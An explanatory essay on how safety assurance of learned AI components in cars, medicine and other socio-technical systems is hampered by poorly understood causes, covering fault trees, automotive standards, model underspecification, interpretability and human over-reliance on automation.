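# Safety assurance of AI components in socio-technical systems when their causal behaviour is poorly understood

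## How safety assurance depends on knowing causes

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that aims to show, with reasons and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use. Engineers developed its methods for aircraft, nuclear reactors, railways and chemical plants. In each field, they ask how people could be harmed, work out which events would have to happen first, and argue that each route to harm is blocked or rare enough to tolerate. All of this depends on causal knowledge. An engineer who does not know what makes a valve stick cannot say how often it will stick, or whether a second valve would stick on the same day.

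Such knowledge is harder to get when part of the system is a learned component, such as the pedestrian detector in a self-driving car, whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data by machine learning rather than from instructions written by a programmer. The difficulty grows when the component works inside a socio-technical system, which includes the technology and the people, organisations, rules and infrastructure that shape what it does. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, writing at the end of 2025 in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still described gaps that engineers must close before AI-based autonomous systems can reach an integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems.

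### Hazards and the case for safety

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, brakes that release by themselves are a hazard because they may kill someone if the vehicle is on a hill, even though they may hurt nobody in an empty car park. A causal factor is anything that contributes to a hazard, such as a worn seal, a wrong line of code, a manager's decision to skip an inspection, or ice on the road. Hazard analysis is the structured search for hazards and how they could arise. Its results go into a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

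In that last definition, "acceptably" brings in risk, which engineers define as the probability of harm combined with its severity. How much risk is tolerable is ultimately a moral judgement by society. The word "stated" limits the claim. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the definition of a safety case in UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, to an older British defence standard that ties the argument to a given application in a given environment. A safety case for driving on motorways therefore does not show that a vehicle is safe on city streets.

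### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the vocabulary that much of safety analysis relies on. A failure occurs when a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant for years until an input or condition activates it. The resulting error may then spread to other parts of the system's state. If it reaches the component's interface, the component fails. That failure is a new fault in the larger system around the component, where it can lead to errors and failures in the same way.

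A defect in hospital infusion pumps shows how faults, errors and failures are linked. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly report in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* that some pumps read a single keystroke as several, so a rate of 10 millilitres an hour could become 100. The fault is that the software does not allow for a bouncing key, and it has no effect until a key bounces. The pump then stores a wrong number, which is the error, and fails when it delivers the drug at ten times the intended rate. For the ward, the failed pump is in turn a fault that a nurse may or may not catch.

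Many errors never get that far. A spare part may take over, or the system may overwrite the wrong value before anything uses it. Engineers can therefore cut the chain in two ways, which *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) draws from the same model. They can remove the cause or stop it from spreading into a hazardous state. For the infusion pump, removing the cause means rewriting the software to ignore a second signal that arrives implausibly fast. Stopping the spread could mean setting a hard upper limit on the flow rate. The limit would also catch the mistake if a nurse typed an extra zero, and its designer need not know which of the two errors happened. But the designer must know which flow rates are dangerous and be sure that nothing can bypass the limit.

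Engineers could never fully trace the causal chain, even in ordinary software. Avižienis and his co-authors define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so calling something the fault is a judgement about causes. They also observe that most faults left in large programs after development are elusive. These faults become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and engineers struggle to reproduce them.

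### A pump with a backup

Fault tree analysis lets engineers do calculations on such chains. H. A. Watson developed it at Bell Laboratories in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from one undesired event, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes, joining them with gates. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, while an OR gate requires at least one.

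Take a plant that needs cooling water, with a main pump, a backup pump and one tank that feeds both. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The main pump fails on 1 demand in 100, the backup on 1 in 50, and the tank is empty on 1 in 10,000. The plant loses its water if both pumps fail or if the tank is empty:

P(no water) ≈ (0.01 × 0.02) + 0.0001 = 0.0003

That is about once in 3,300 demands. The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that cause the top event. One is the failure of both pumps, and the other is the failure of the tank alone, which deserves attention because the tank has no backup.

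The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on three assumptions. One is that the list of causes is complete. If a maintenance crew has left the shared outlet valve closed on 1 demand in 500, and the tree omits this cause, the true probability is about 0.0023, nearly eight times the calculated one. Nothing in the tree would reveal the omission.

To build the tree, the analyst must also know how the causes link together. The AND gate is correct only if one pump alone can cool the plant. If the plant needs both pumps on hot days, the gate should be an OR, and the probability of losing adequate cooling on those days rises to about 0.03, a hundredfold increase, even though each pump is as reliable as before.

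Finally, multiplying 0.01 by 0.02 assumes the pumps fail independently. If dirt in the water causes one in ten main-pump failures and always stops the backup too, both pumps fail on roughly 0.0012 of demands, about six times the 0.0002 given by multiplying.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that a fault tree covers only the causes the analyst considers realistic. One of its examples is a container for bringing samples back to Earth, which must have a probability of leakage no higher than 1 in 10 million. If each seal fails with probability 1 in 1,000 and the seals fail independently, three seals in a row will all fail with probability 1 in a billion, which meets the requirement. But identical seals have a history of failing together, and the handbook cites the space shuttle's booster rockets as an example. If even one seal failure in a hundred involved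 all three seals, the container would leak with a probability of 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the allowed maximum.

These trees also include probabilities of human error. In the handbook's example of a thruster that keeps firing after the cutoff command, by far the largest contribution to the probability comes from a timer not running out combined with an operator not pressing the emergency switch. The example uses a hypothetical probability of 1 in 100 for the operator's error, and most of the final result depends on that figure.

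### What software has to show

Software does not wear out, and every copy contains the same mistakes, so a failure rate is harder to justify for software than for a pump. Engineers rely more on arguments about requirements. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly drew the "4+1" principles, four principles and another that cuts across them, from standards for aircraft, railways, cars and industrial equipment. These standards differ considerably in their terms and demands.

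Engineers must first write safety requirements for each way the software could contribute to a hazard. For the infusion pump, one such requirement could be that the software never count one keystroke as two. A general requirement that the software be correct would not be enough, because it isn't tied to a particular danger.

As designers turn these requirements into detailed ones, they must preserve the original purpose. An Airbus A320 that landed in heavy rain at Warsaw in September 1993 shows how this can go wrong. The high-level requirement was sensible. It said that the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, must not deploy in the air. In the detailed design, the software released the spoilers only if there was enough weight on both main landing-gear legs or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and it released the thrust reversers only on the weight condition.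 Neither condition held at Warsaw, because the crew had banked for a crosswind that did not come, so the aircraft touched down on one leg, and the wheel slid on the flooded runway without spinning up. The software worked exactly to its specification, but the aircraft ran off the runway and two of the 70 people on board died.

The developers must then show that the finished software meets its requirements. Investigators of the lost Mars Polar Lander thought a software error had probably shut down the descent engines too early, and they judged that testers had not tested the software enough with brief, false touchdown signals.

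They must also look for dangerous behaviour that the design itself has introduced. On a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth in 2005, the autopilot behaved dangerously because of an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The software had correctly ignored the accelerometer, but a restart cleared the record of the fault. When a backup accelerometer failed, the software started using the broken one again.

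The "+1" is that confidence in meeting the other principles should match how much the software contributes to the risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Because engineers judged the two to be independent, they could accept less evidence for the software. This argument relies on the same assumption of independence as the AND gate for the two pumps. The principles are harder to apply to a learned component because each depends on someone being able to state what the software should do and foresee how it might do otherwise.

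### Chance and lack of knowledge

The figure of 1 in 100 for the main pump involves two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance, since nobody can tell whether the pump will start tomorrow even if its long-run failure rate is known exactly. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. If the 1 in 100 is based on three failures in 300 starts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 3%. Data from thousands more starts would narrow that range without making the pump more reliable.

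Analysts may also not know the correct shape of the fault tree, and then a wider range around each number gives little protection. Allowing for a main-pump failure rate of 3% still doesn't account for the closed outlet valve. Treating that omission as chance leads people to collect more data on the pumps when they should be inspecting the plant.

Engineers know about some of the gaps in their knowledge. For example, they may be aware that they have never run the pumps in freezing weather, and they can test them in the cold, forbid winter use or add a heater. They don't know about other gaps, perhaps because nobody has considered that jellyfish could block the intake. Engineers can list a known gap in a safety case and argue about it, but they have only indirect evidence about unknown gaps, such as a broad search for hazards or a long period of use without surprises. Burton uses the term ontological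 uncertainty for insufficient knowledge about the range of inputs a component will meet, and counts it among the causes of weaknesses in machine-learning models.

### Harm with nothing broken

Nothing had broken on the Airbus at Warsaw, and the car industry had to change how it defines safety because its systems can also cause harm without anything breaking. ISO 26262, its main standard for electronic systems, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or a departure from the design intent. Koopman and Widen point out the implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

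That works tolerably well for an airbag but less well for a car that has to interpret a street, because a car with working sensors and bug-free code can still misread what is there. The International Organization for Standardization therefore issued a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". ISO (2022) lists in the introduction causes of danger that don't require a fault, including an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to varied sensor inputs, and adds that these matter particularly in systems that use machine learning. The new definition of a hazard replaces "malfunctioning" behaviour with "hazardous" behaviour. The standard, which ISO has since listed for revision, provides three terms that are useful well beyond cars.

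The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. A human driver could be left to judge when conditions had gone beyond this domain. Koopman and Widen argue that a vehicle without a driver must enforce the domain's limits itself and respond acceptably when a sudden change takes it outside them.

A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing is broken. For example, the specification may omit an uncommon road sign, or a sensor's range may be too short. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The poor classification is the insufficiency, and the triggering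 condition is whatever about that sign and moment caused the error. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed an articulated bus, tracked its front half but ignored its rear half, and drove into the bus. The bus's articulation fits the role of triggering condition.

Several insufficiencies may have to coincide to cause harm. ISO gives the example of a motorway assistant that steers by itself while a camera checks that the driver is watching. An accident requires one condition that makes the system steer wrongly, another that stops the camera from detecting inattention, and an inattentive driver. A fault tree would join these three with an AND gate. Multiplying their probabilities would give a reassuringly small number, but this assumes they are independent, and a long drive at night might bring on all three.

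It is open to dispute whether any of this needed a separate standard. An insufficiency resembles a dormant fault, and a triggering condition resembles the input that activates it. ISO concedes that insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but defends treating them separately because they call for different measures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that developers must now coordinate two sets of activities, and that ISO 26262 still offers no way to validate a safety concept in the presence of sensor noise. These are reasonable complaints about paperwork and coverage, but the distinction does affect what an investigator can look for. A coding fault is a departure from the specification, so a reviewer can in principle find it by comparing the code with the specification. That comparison will not reveal a gap in the specification itself.

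ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Burton writes the statistical goal as a condition on the inputs that satisfy the assumptions about the operational design domain. The component must meet its safety requirements on at least a set share of these inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs.

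A detector's overall failure rate depends on how often it meets each kind of scene, which, as Burton says, nobody can characterise perfectly for something as complex as driving. Suppose a detector fails in 1 foggy scene out of 100 and in 1 clear scene out of 100,000. If 1% of the test scenes are foggy, it fails in about 0.011% of them. On a coast where 10% of scenes are foggy, it fails in about 0.1%, nine times as often. Engineers who know that fog is the cause can correct for the difference, but those who have only the overall failure rate have no reason to suspect that it will change.

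## Why a learned component's errors are hard to trace to causes

To find out that fog makes a detector fail, someone has to trace its wrong outputs back to a cause. An engineer can open a failed pump and look for the worn part. But a learned component contains millions or even billions of numbers, and no engineer chose any of them for a reason, because a training procedure adjusted them until the outputs matched the training examples. Engineers can still say in general how such a component leads to harm, but they struggle to give the specifics.

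### From training data to an unsafe action

Burton extends the chain of fault, error and failure to machine learning. The chain starts with limits in the training data or the model's design. Suppose the developers of a pedestrian detector collected most of their images on dry summer days, when few people carry umbrellas. Training on those images may leave the model with an insufficiency, such as difficulty recognising people whose heads and shoulders are hidden. The insufficiency has no effect until the car meets a triggering condition, such as a man crossing the road under a large umbrella. The model then wrongly outputs an empty road.

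In Burton's scheme, an error in the model's output is not yet a failure of the component, because post-processing comes between the output and the car's actions. Post-processing might compare the camera's result with radar data, suppress outputs for images unlike those in the training set, or reject implausible changes, such as a pedestrian who disappears between two frames. The component fails only if these checks do not compensate for the error and the car could act unsafely as a result, for example by keeping its speed.

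Engineers can intervene at any of these points, but whether a check works depends on what causes the errors it has to catch. For example, a tracker might keep tracking a pedestrian through four consecutive missed frames and lose them at the fifth. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 1 frame out of 100 (an invented figure) and the misses are independent, five in a row will occur about once in 10 billion frames. But if the overall miss rate is the same and one missed frame in ten belongs to a run of ten caused by a single umbrella, the tracker will lose a pedestrian about once in 10,000 frames. Burton's example requirement for a pedestrian detector therefore concerns sequences of images rather than single images.

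Burton also lists causes of errors in such a detector, along with countermeasures, but some causes lack a measure for either design or operation. If the surroundings have changed since training, the list includes no design measure, only the detection of unfamiliar inputs in operation. For some misclassifications, developers can balance the training set, but the list includes no measure for use in operation. An engineer who has traced an error to the wrong cause may therefore put effort into a measure that cannot help.

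### The safety contract

Burton states what the component must achieve as a contract. Write i for an input, such as one camera image, and M(i) for the component's output. A(i) means that the input meets the assumptions, for instance that it is daytime and the lens is clean. G(i, M(i)) means that the output meets the guarantees, for instance that it locates every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest 20 centimetres. The contract is:

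For every input i: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

Nobody can check this for every image a street might produce, and for realistic components some errors will always remain. Burton therefore gives a probabilistic form, in which AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the component meets its guarantees:

P(G(i, M(i)), given A(i)) ≥ AC

The detector fails in 1 foggy scene out of 100 and almost never in clear ones. If AC is set at 99.95%, it passes where 1% of scenes are foggy, because it meets its guarantees in 99.989% of scenes there. On the coast, where 10% of scenes are foggy, it meets them in 99.90% and breaks the contract. On a test set that engineers had deliberately made half foggy, the figure would be 99.5%.

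Engineers can correct for fog once they know it affects the model, but they can't correct for every such condition because they have no complete list. Even 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or low sun, would give more than a million combinations, and the model may also respond to image features that nobody thought to record. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses an established software term, "operational profile", for the probability of each possible input. For images, the profile covers every arrangement of pixels, so engineers can only approximate it from the data they have collected.

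*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) notes that assumptions about a component's inputs can stop being valid when the surroundings change or when developers adapt the system to a new task. It describes the resulting problem as not knowing how far the estimated failure rate is from the actual one. Testing against a target failure rate does not remove that difference if the test has the wrong mix of conditions, however many scenes it includes. Developers often cannot directly measure whether a component meets its safety guarantee, so they measure properties such as robustness and have to assume that these go together with safe outputs.

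### What the component should have done

Engineers judge whether an output is wrong by comparing it with what the component should have done, but most learned components have no complete written specification of this. Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call this the semantic gap. It exists where the conditions that normally allow engineers to specify the intended function completely are missing.

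The requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test. Burton points out that developers must decide which characteristics make something a pedestrian, how far away or hidden a pedestrian can be before the component is no longer required to detect one, and how many misclassifications in a row the system can tolerate. A child on her father's shoulders could count as one pedestrian or two. The people who label the training images decide such cases one at a time, perhaps without noticing, and their decisions become part of the specification. For this reason, *Addressing uncertainty* treats the data sets as an implicit specification. It warns that manual labelling can have a high error rate, and that unconscious bias may concentrate the errors in particular classes of input.

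The same work attributes the semantic gap partly to the complexity of the system and its surroundings, and partly to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A driver who hears "take care near the school" fills in the details from her own understanding of children and traffic, whereas a component that takes over her decisions has only what its developers put into the requirements and the data.

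Some errors involve things that the developers left out. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) uses the example of a camera whose software classifies objects as cars or pedestrians. Uncertainty about whether an object is a car or a pedestrian is epistemic, and more images of both may reduce it. But the object could be neither, such as a horse. The remedy then is to study the domain more thoroughly and extend the list of objects. If the component reports the horse as a car, an investigator who looks only for confusion between cars and pedestrians will miss that horses were not on the list.

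### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even if the requirements were complete, developers would still choose a model largely by its score on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training examples but is kept back for testing. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on such data.

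One study trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same images, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random elements of training. On ordinary test images, the copies were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was of little use for predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

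Other changes had much less effect. When the researchers altered the brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The experiment is good evidence that an arbitrary choice in training can matter a great deal under some conditions, but the maker of a particular product cannot use it to predict how much such a choice will matter in that product.

The researchers found a similar pattern in a medical model designed for real use, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared ten versions that differed only in random initialisation at the last stage of training. Performance varied more between versions on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth. A hospital that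 tested them only on familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, looked at what this means for individual patients. They trained 1,500 classifiers on five kinds of medical image, in groups of 50 whose members differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests could distinguish only two models from the best in their group. Yet the models in a group disagreed on 1.2% to 50% of cases, depending on the kind of image and network.

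The 50% figure comes from breast ultrasound and needs some caution, because with one type of network, accuracies on that task differed by up to 16 percentage points within a group. The failure to tell the models apart therefore probably reflects limited test data as well as real equivalence. Better models also disagreed less. When a larger network raised average accuracy on breast ultrasound from 84.7% to 89.1%, the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 points. On some images, though, all the models gave the same wrong diagnosis, so even unanimous agreement does not guarantee a correct one.

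A model may misread a medical scan that another model would have read correctly because the two were trained with different random seeds. The seed is strictly a cause of the error, but it isn't a fault an engineer can repair.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that if candidate models are tested on unusual data and the best is kept, its good result may be an accident, because its behaviour still depends on hidden assumptions and it could fail unexpectedly elsewhere. Researchers are still studying when separately trained models can be expected to agree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) addresses this question for models that learn from independent samples of the same kind of data.

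### Cues that work only in the training data

Sometimes the wrong cue is informative in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that depended strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the skin around lesions they judged to be cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph did not contain, so the ink helped to predict the label. Using the ink would also improve the model's score on a test with more photographs from the same source, since they would contain it too. In practice the model is supposed to contribute to the doctor's judgement, so it may be used before the doctor has marked the skin.

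Retraining the model several times could help an engineer distinguish this from underspecification. If the data favour a cue, every run should produce a model with the same defect, whereas different runs may produce models with different shortcuts if the data leave the choice open. If the error persists across runs, the data are the most likely cause.

The engineer would still have to identify the cue. Ink is easy to notice once someone looks at the photographs, but a slight colour cast from the camera in one clinic, where most patients have cancer, would be much harder to spot.

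### Similar inputs, different outputs

Dong and colleagues stress that machine learning often lacks robustness. A small change to an image, perhaps from sensor noise or an attacker, can change the label that the model gives it. Engineers therefore can't safely assume that a learned component which works at two nearby settings also works between them, as they often do with other components. For example, if an infusion pump delivers the right dose at 10 and at 12 millilitres an hour, few people would worry about 11.

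Dong and colleagues cite evidence that such images are not simply ambiguous. In real image data sets, the distance between images with different true labels was normally at least six times the size of the small changes used in robustness studies. A change that small therefore does not turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, so if the component's label changes, one of its two labels is wrong.

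Robustness alone is not enough. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every image "dog", which is perfectly robust but useless. They therefore count the inputs near a given image that receive the true label, weighting each by how often it occurs.

Hazard analysis is harder for a learned component because passing a test is weaker evidence about similar cases than engineers are used to. The condition that triggers an error may also have no name. An analyst can record "fog" or "low sun" in a hazard log and ask a meteorologist how often it occurs, but a particular pattern of sensor noise that changes how the component classifies one image fits none of the usual categories.

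### Explanations from inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out, after training, what the numbers inside a model do. One tool, the attribution graph, maps how much parts of the input and internal features contribute to an output. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) applies these graphs to language models whose answers change after a small change to the prompt. The graphs come from a replacement model, which substitutes more readable parts for some of the original ones. The researchers compared each replacement with its original, because an explanation of the replacement is evidence about the original only as far as the two behave alike. Even when their answers match, the two models might reach them in different ways.

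Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, provide some of the measurements that a safety engineer would want. They traced failures of small language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each failure they took the first wrong token and a better alternative, and calculated how strongly the model favoured the wrong one:

Δ = score(wrong token) − score(better token)

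Their method passes this difference backwards through the model's layers, dividing it among earlier parts of the computation until each input token has a share. A positive share supports the wrong choice and a negative share counts against it. In one case, a model used a comma even though the user had told it not to use any. The word "commas" in the instruction had no negative share, but it had a clear one in a larger model of the same family.

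The researchers started with 926 failures in instruction-following, mathematics, coding and long tasks that require software tools. To analyse a failure, they needed an alternative token that would put the model back on a correct path. Often they found none, and only about a fifth of the failures met all their conditions, ranging from 17% to 41% depending on the benchmark.

On three of the four benchmarks, the shares of the input tokens alone revealed a recognisable pattern in most of these cases. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. In mathematics, a substantial fraction of cases remained unexplained even after the researchers drew attribution graphs. For example, one model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 and correctly began the answer with 1.4, but wrote the next digit as 0 instead of 1. The researchers think that explaining this error may require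 tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

Some of this evidence is causal. The researchers masked the tokens with the highest shares and found that masking about two on average was enough to turn the model away from its error. They also followed another model through successive stages of training and found that the largest changes in its shares came early in fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model further on example answers. This narrows down when the weakness diminished but doesn't identify which examples were responsible.

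I would not expect a hazard analyst to be satisfied with this.

The analyst needs to know which other inputs would cause the same error, how often they occur, and what in the data or design produced the weakness. Tan and colleagues' method starts from a known failure and covers one part of Burton's chain, from the input to the wrong output. It does not trace the error to the training data or identify untried inputs that would cause it. The method could explain at most about a fifth of the failures. It was tested on language models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to a detector that works on camera images.

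Interpretability could still help an analyst decide what to test. If a method highlights the ink in a photograph, the analyst can erase the ink and see whether the diagnosis changes. Burton gives heat maps of images a similar supporting role, alongside more direct measurements of error. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also judge that interpretability has so far done little to reduce epistemic uncertainty about how AI models behave.

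### Unknown faults in ordinary software

A software engineer might object that little of this is new. Large conventional programs also go into service with unknown faults, and no one person understands a program of several million lines. The specification of ordinary software can also fail to capture what its designers meant, as the Warsaw landing shows.

The objection is right that causal knowledge was never complete. Burton regards inferring safety from limited evidence as inherent in most safety assurance, with or without machine learning. Engineers have also long tested software without knowing all its faults. Dong and colleagues point out that testing based on the operational profile is an established practice for conventional systems, supported by industry standards.

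At Warsaw, engineers could point to the 72-knot condition in the design and explain why it had kept the spoilers closed. Touzet and colleagues note that developers of web search engines can similarly explain what individual lines and files of code do and investigate why a search gave a particular result. They contrast this with advanced AI models, whose developers have no such design to consult because the internal structure comes from fitting the model to data. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation*, a report written to advise Britain's nuclear regulator, also finds that engineers often cannot easily walk through the decisions of machine-learning algorithms.

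Conventional software and learned models differ less in stability than it may seem. Conventional software can also change its behaviour abruptly, as the Airbus software did at 72 knots, and a trained model with fixed weights normally gives the same output for exactly the same input. But the 72-knot threshold was part of a written design, so a reviewer could have asked what would happen on a flooded runway. Engineers mostly discover such boundaries in a learned model by testing inputs on either side of them.

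Learned components are also harder to repair. A correction to the infusion pump's software may break something else, but engineers can see which other parts use the corrected code and retest them. To repair the detector that missed the man with the umbrella, developers would probably add images and retrain it, which can change weights throughout the model. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a smaller network with a larger one in their X-ray study, average accuracy barely changed (83.0% to 82.8%), but the level of agreement among the 50 models changed for 13.4% of the images. Replacing the network is a bigger step than adding images, so this may overstate the effect of an ordinary repair. But the result shows that behaviour can change in many individual cases while average accuracy stays steady, and developers who had relied on the old model's behaviour in those cases would need new evidence.

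## People who operate, supervise or rely on the component

A retrained model can also make errors that the people who work with it don't expect. A radiologist who has learned to double-check the old model on one kind of scan may not know that the new version makes its mistakes on another. This matters because many safety arguments depend on a person noticing the component's errors and correcting them in time.

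### The driver in the risk calculation

The car industry gives this person a formal place in its calculations. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, explain that engineers who follow ISO 26262 treat the risk of a hazard as a function of three things:

R = F(f, C, S)

Here f is how often the hazardous event occurs and S is the severity of the harm. C is controllability, the ability of the people in danger to react correctly and in time. If most drivers could easily brake a car whose cruise control has stuck, engineers can rate the risk lower.

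This made sense for the electronics of the 1990s, when the driver always steered. The Vienna Convention on road traffic likewise requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. Monkhouse and colleagues point out that the rating is based on the assumption that a driver who is part of the control loop always knows what is going on. A driver whose car steers itself may be slower to see a hazard and may take over clumsily. Yet engineers have typically judged controllability at a desk, through what the paper calls "energetic discussions about probable driver controllability".

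A discussion seems unlikely to produce a reliable figure for how well drivers take over. *When Context Dominates* (2026) notes that this depends on the combination of the driver's state, the road scene and the kind of distraction. A driver who copes well with a phone call on an empty road may cope badly with the same call at a junction.

### Errors that coincide

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine errs in 1 case out of 100 and the person checking it misses 1 error in 20. If the two are independent, 1 case in 2,000 slips through:

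0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

But the second number has to be the share of the machine's actual errors that the person misses. If the person misses 8 in 20 of those errors, the result is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, or 1 case in 250, which is eight times the earlier figure for the same machine and person.

The lower figure might come from a test in which engineers planted obvious mistakes and told people to look for them. Mistakes may be harder to catch in use. Fog may hide a pedestrian from the driver as well as the camera, and a plausible wrong diagnosis may persuade a doctor who would have been right without it. Supervisors also have little reason to keep checking a machine that is nearly always right. Engineers who don't know what causes the machine's errors have no good way to choose realistic ones for a test.

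### Doctors with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that measured how far wrong advice can mislead physicians. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

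Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Wrong advice would then have raised the rate of wrong diagnoses from about 1 in 10 to nearly 4 in 10. Some physicians in the second group may never have seen the wrong advice, since about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

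The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether a flawed assistant is worse than none. It also planted errors in half the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Physicians who repeatedly see bad advice might become suspicious, in which case the trial understates how readily they would accept a rare error. Over-reliance also does not have to cancel the benefit of a good AI system. In a large Swedish mammography trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it.

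### Attention over hours and weeks

Supervising a machine for a long time differs from judging a piece of advice because there is usually nothing to correct. People usually get worse at such tasks the longer they go on. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this "vigilance decrement" one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although more than 75 years of research have not settled why it happens. Hancock argues that it is largely a product of artificial laboratory tasks. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* replies that drivers of automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. Without an agreed mechanism, an engineer can't use how quickly attention faded in one job to predict how quickly it will fade in a new one.

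In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied 29 drivers around Boston, who each drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks. Pilot Assist keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead but requires the driver to stay in charge. Cameras recorded when drivers used a phone, ate, groomed themselves or took both hands off the wheel.

The drivers took part in three groups because Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study. In the first two groups, the odds of such behaviour with Pilot Assist on were higher in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group was often distracted from the start. Its members spent 22.6% of their motorway driving, with or without the automation, on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, compared with 13.4% and 11.8% for the other groups.

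Oddly, the third group had the newest warnings, which became more urgent in colour and sound if the driver did not hold the wheel. But the researchers had also shifted the emphasis of this group's training from the system's limitations to its benefits. With nine or ten people in each group, the study cannot separate the effects of the warnings, the training and the individual drivers. The drivers also chose when to use Pilot Assist. Some may have waited to eat until they were on quiet stretches of road, where a glance away matters less. The study did not measure how many hazards drivers missed.

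The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures of automation when failures are rare. In the invented example, suppose that engineers halve the machine's error rate to 1 in 200, but the supervisor comes to trust it more and misses 16 errors in 20 instead of 8. An error would still go undetected in 1 case in 250.

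### A wrong picture of the machine

A driver can also watch the road and still fail to act. Monkhouse and colleagues use engineer Mica Endsley's model of situational awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. A driver who sees a pedestrian but wrongly expects the car to brake fails at the third level. The NTSB warns that product names such as Autopilot and ProPilot can add to public confusion about how much a car can do by itself.

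Reminders meant to keep drivers attentive can mislead them about their own job. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 people new to partial automation as they used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. According to Malay Mail (2024), they responded to the car's attention reminders in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which mostly kept the warnings from escalating.

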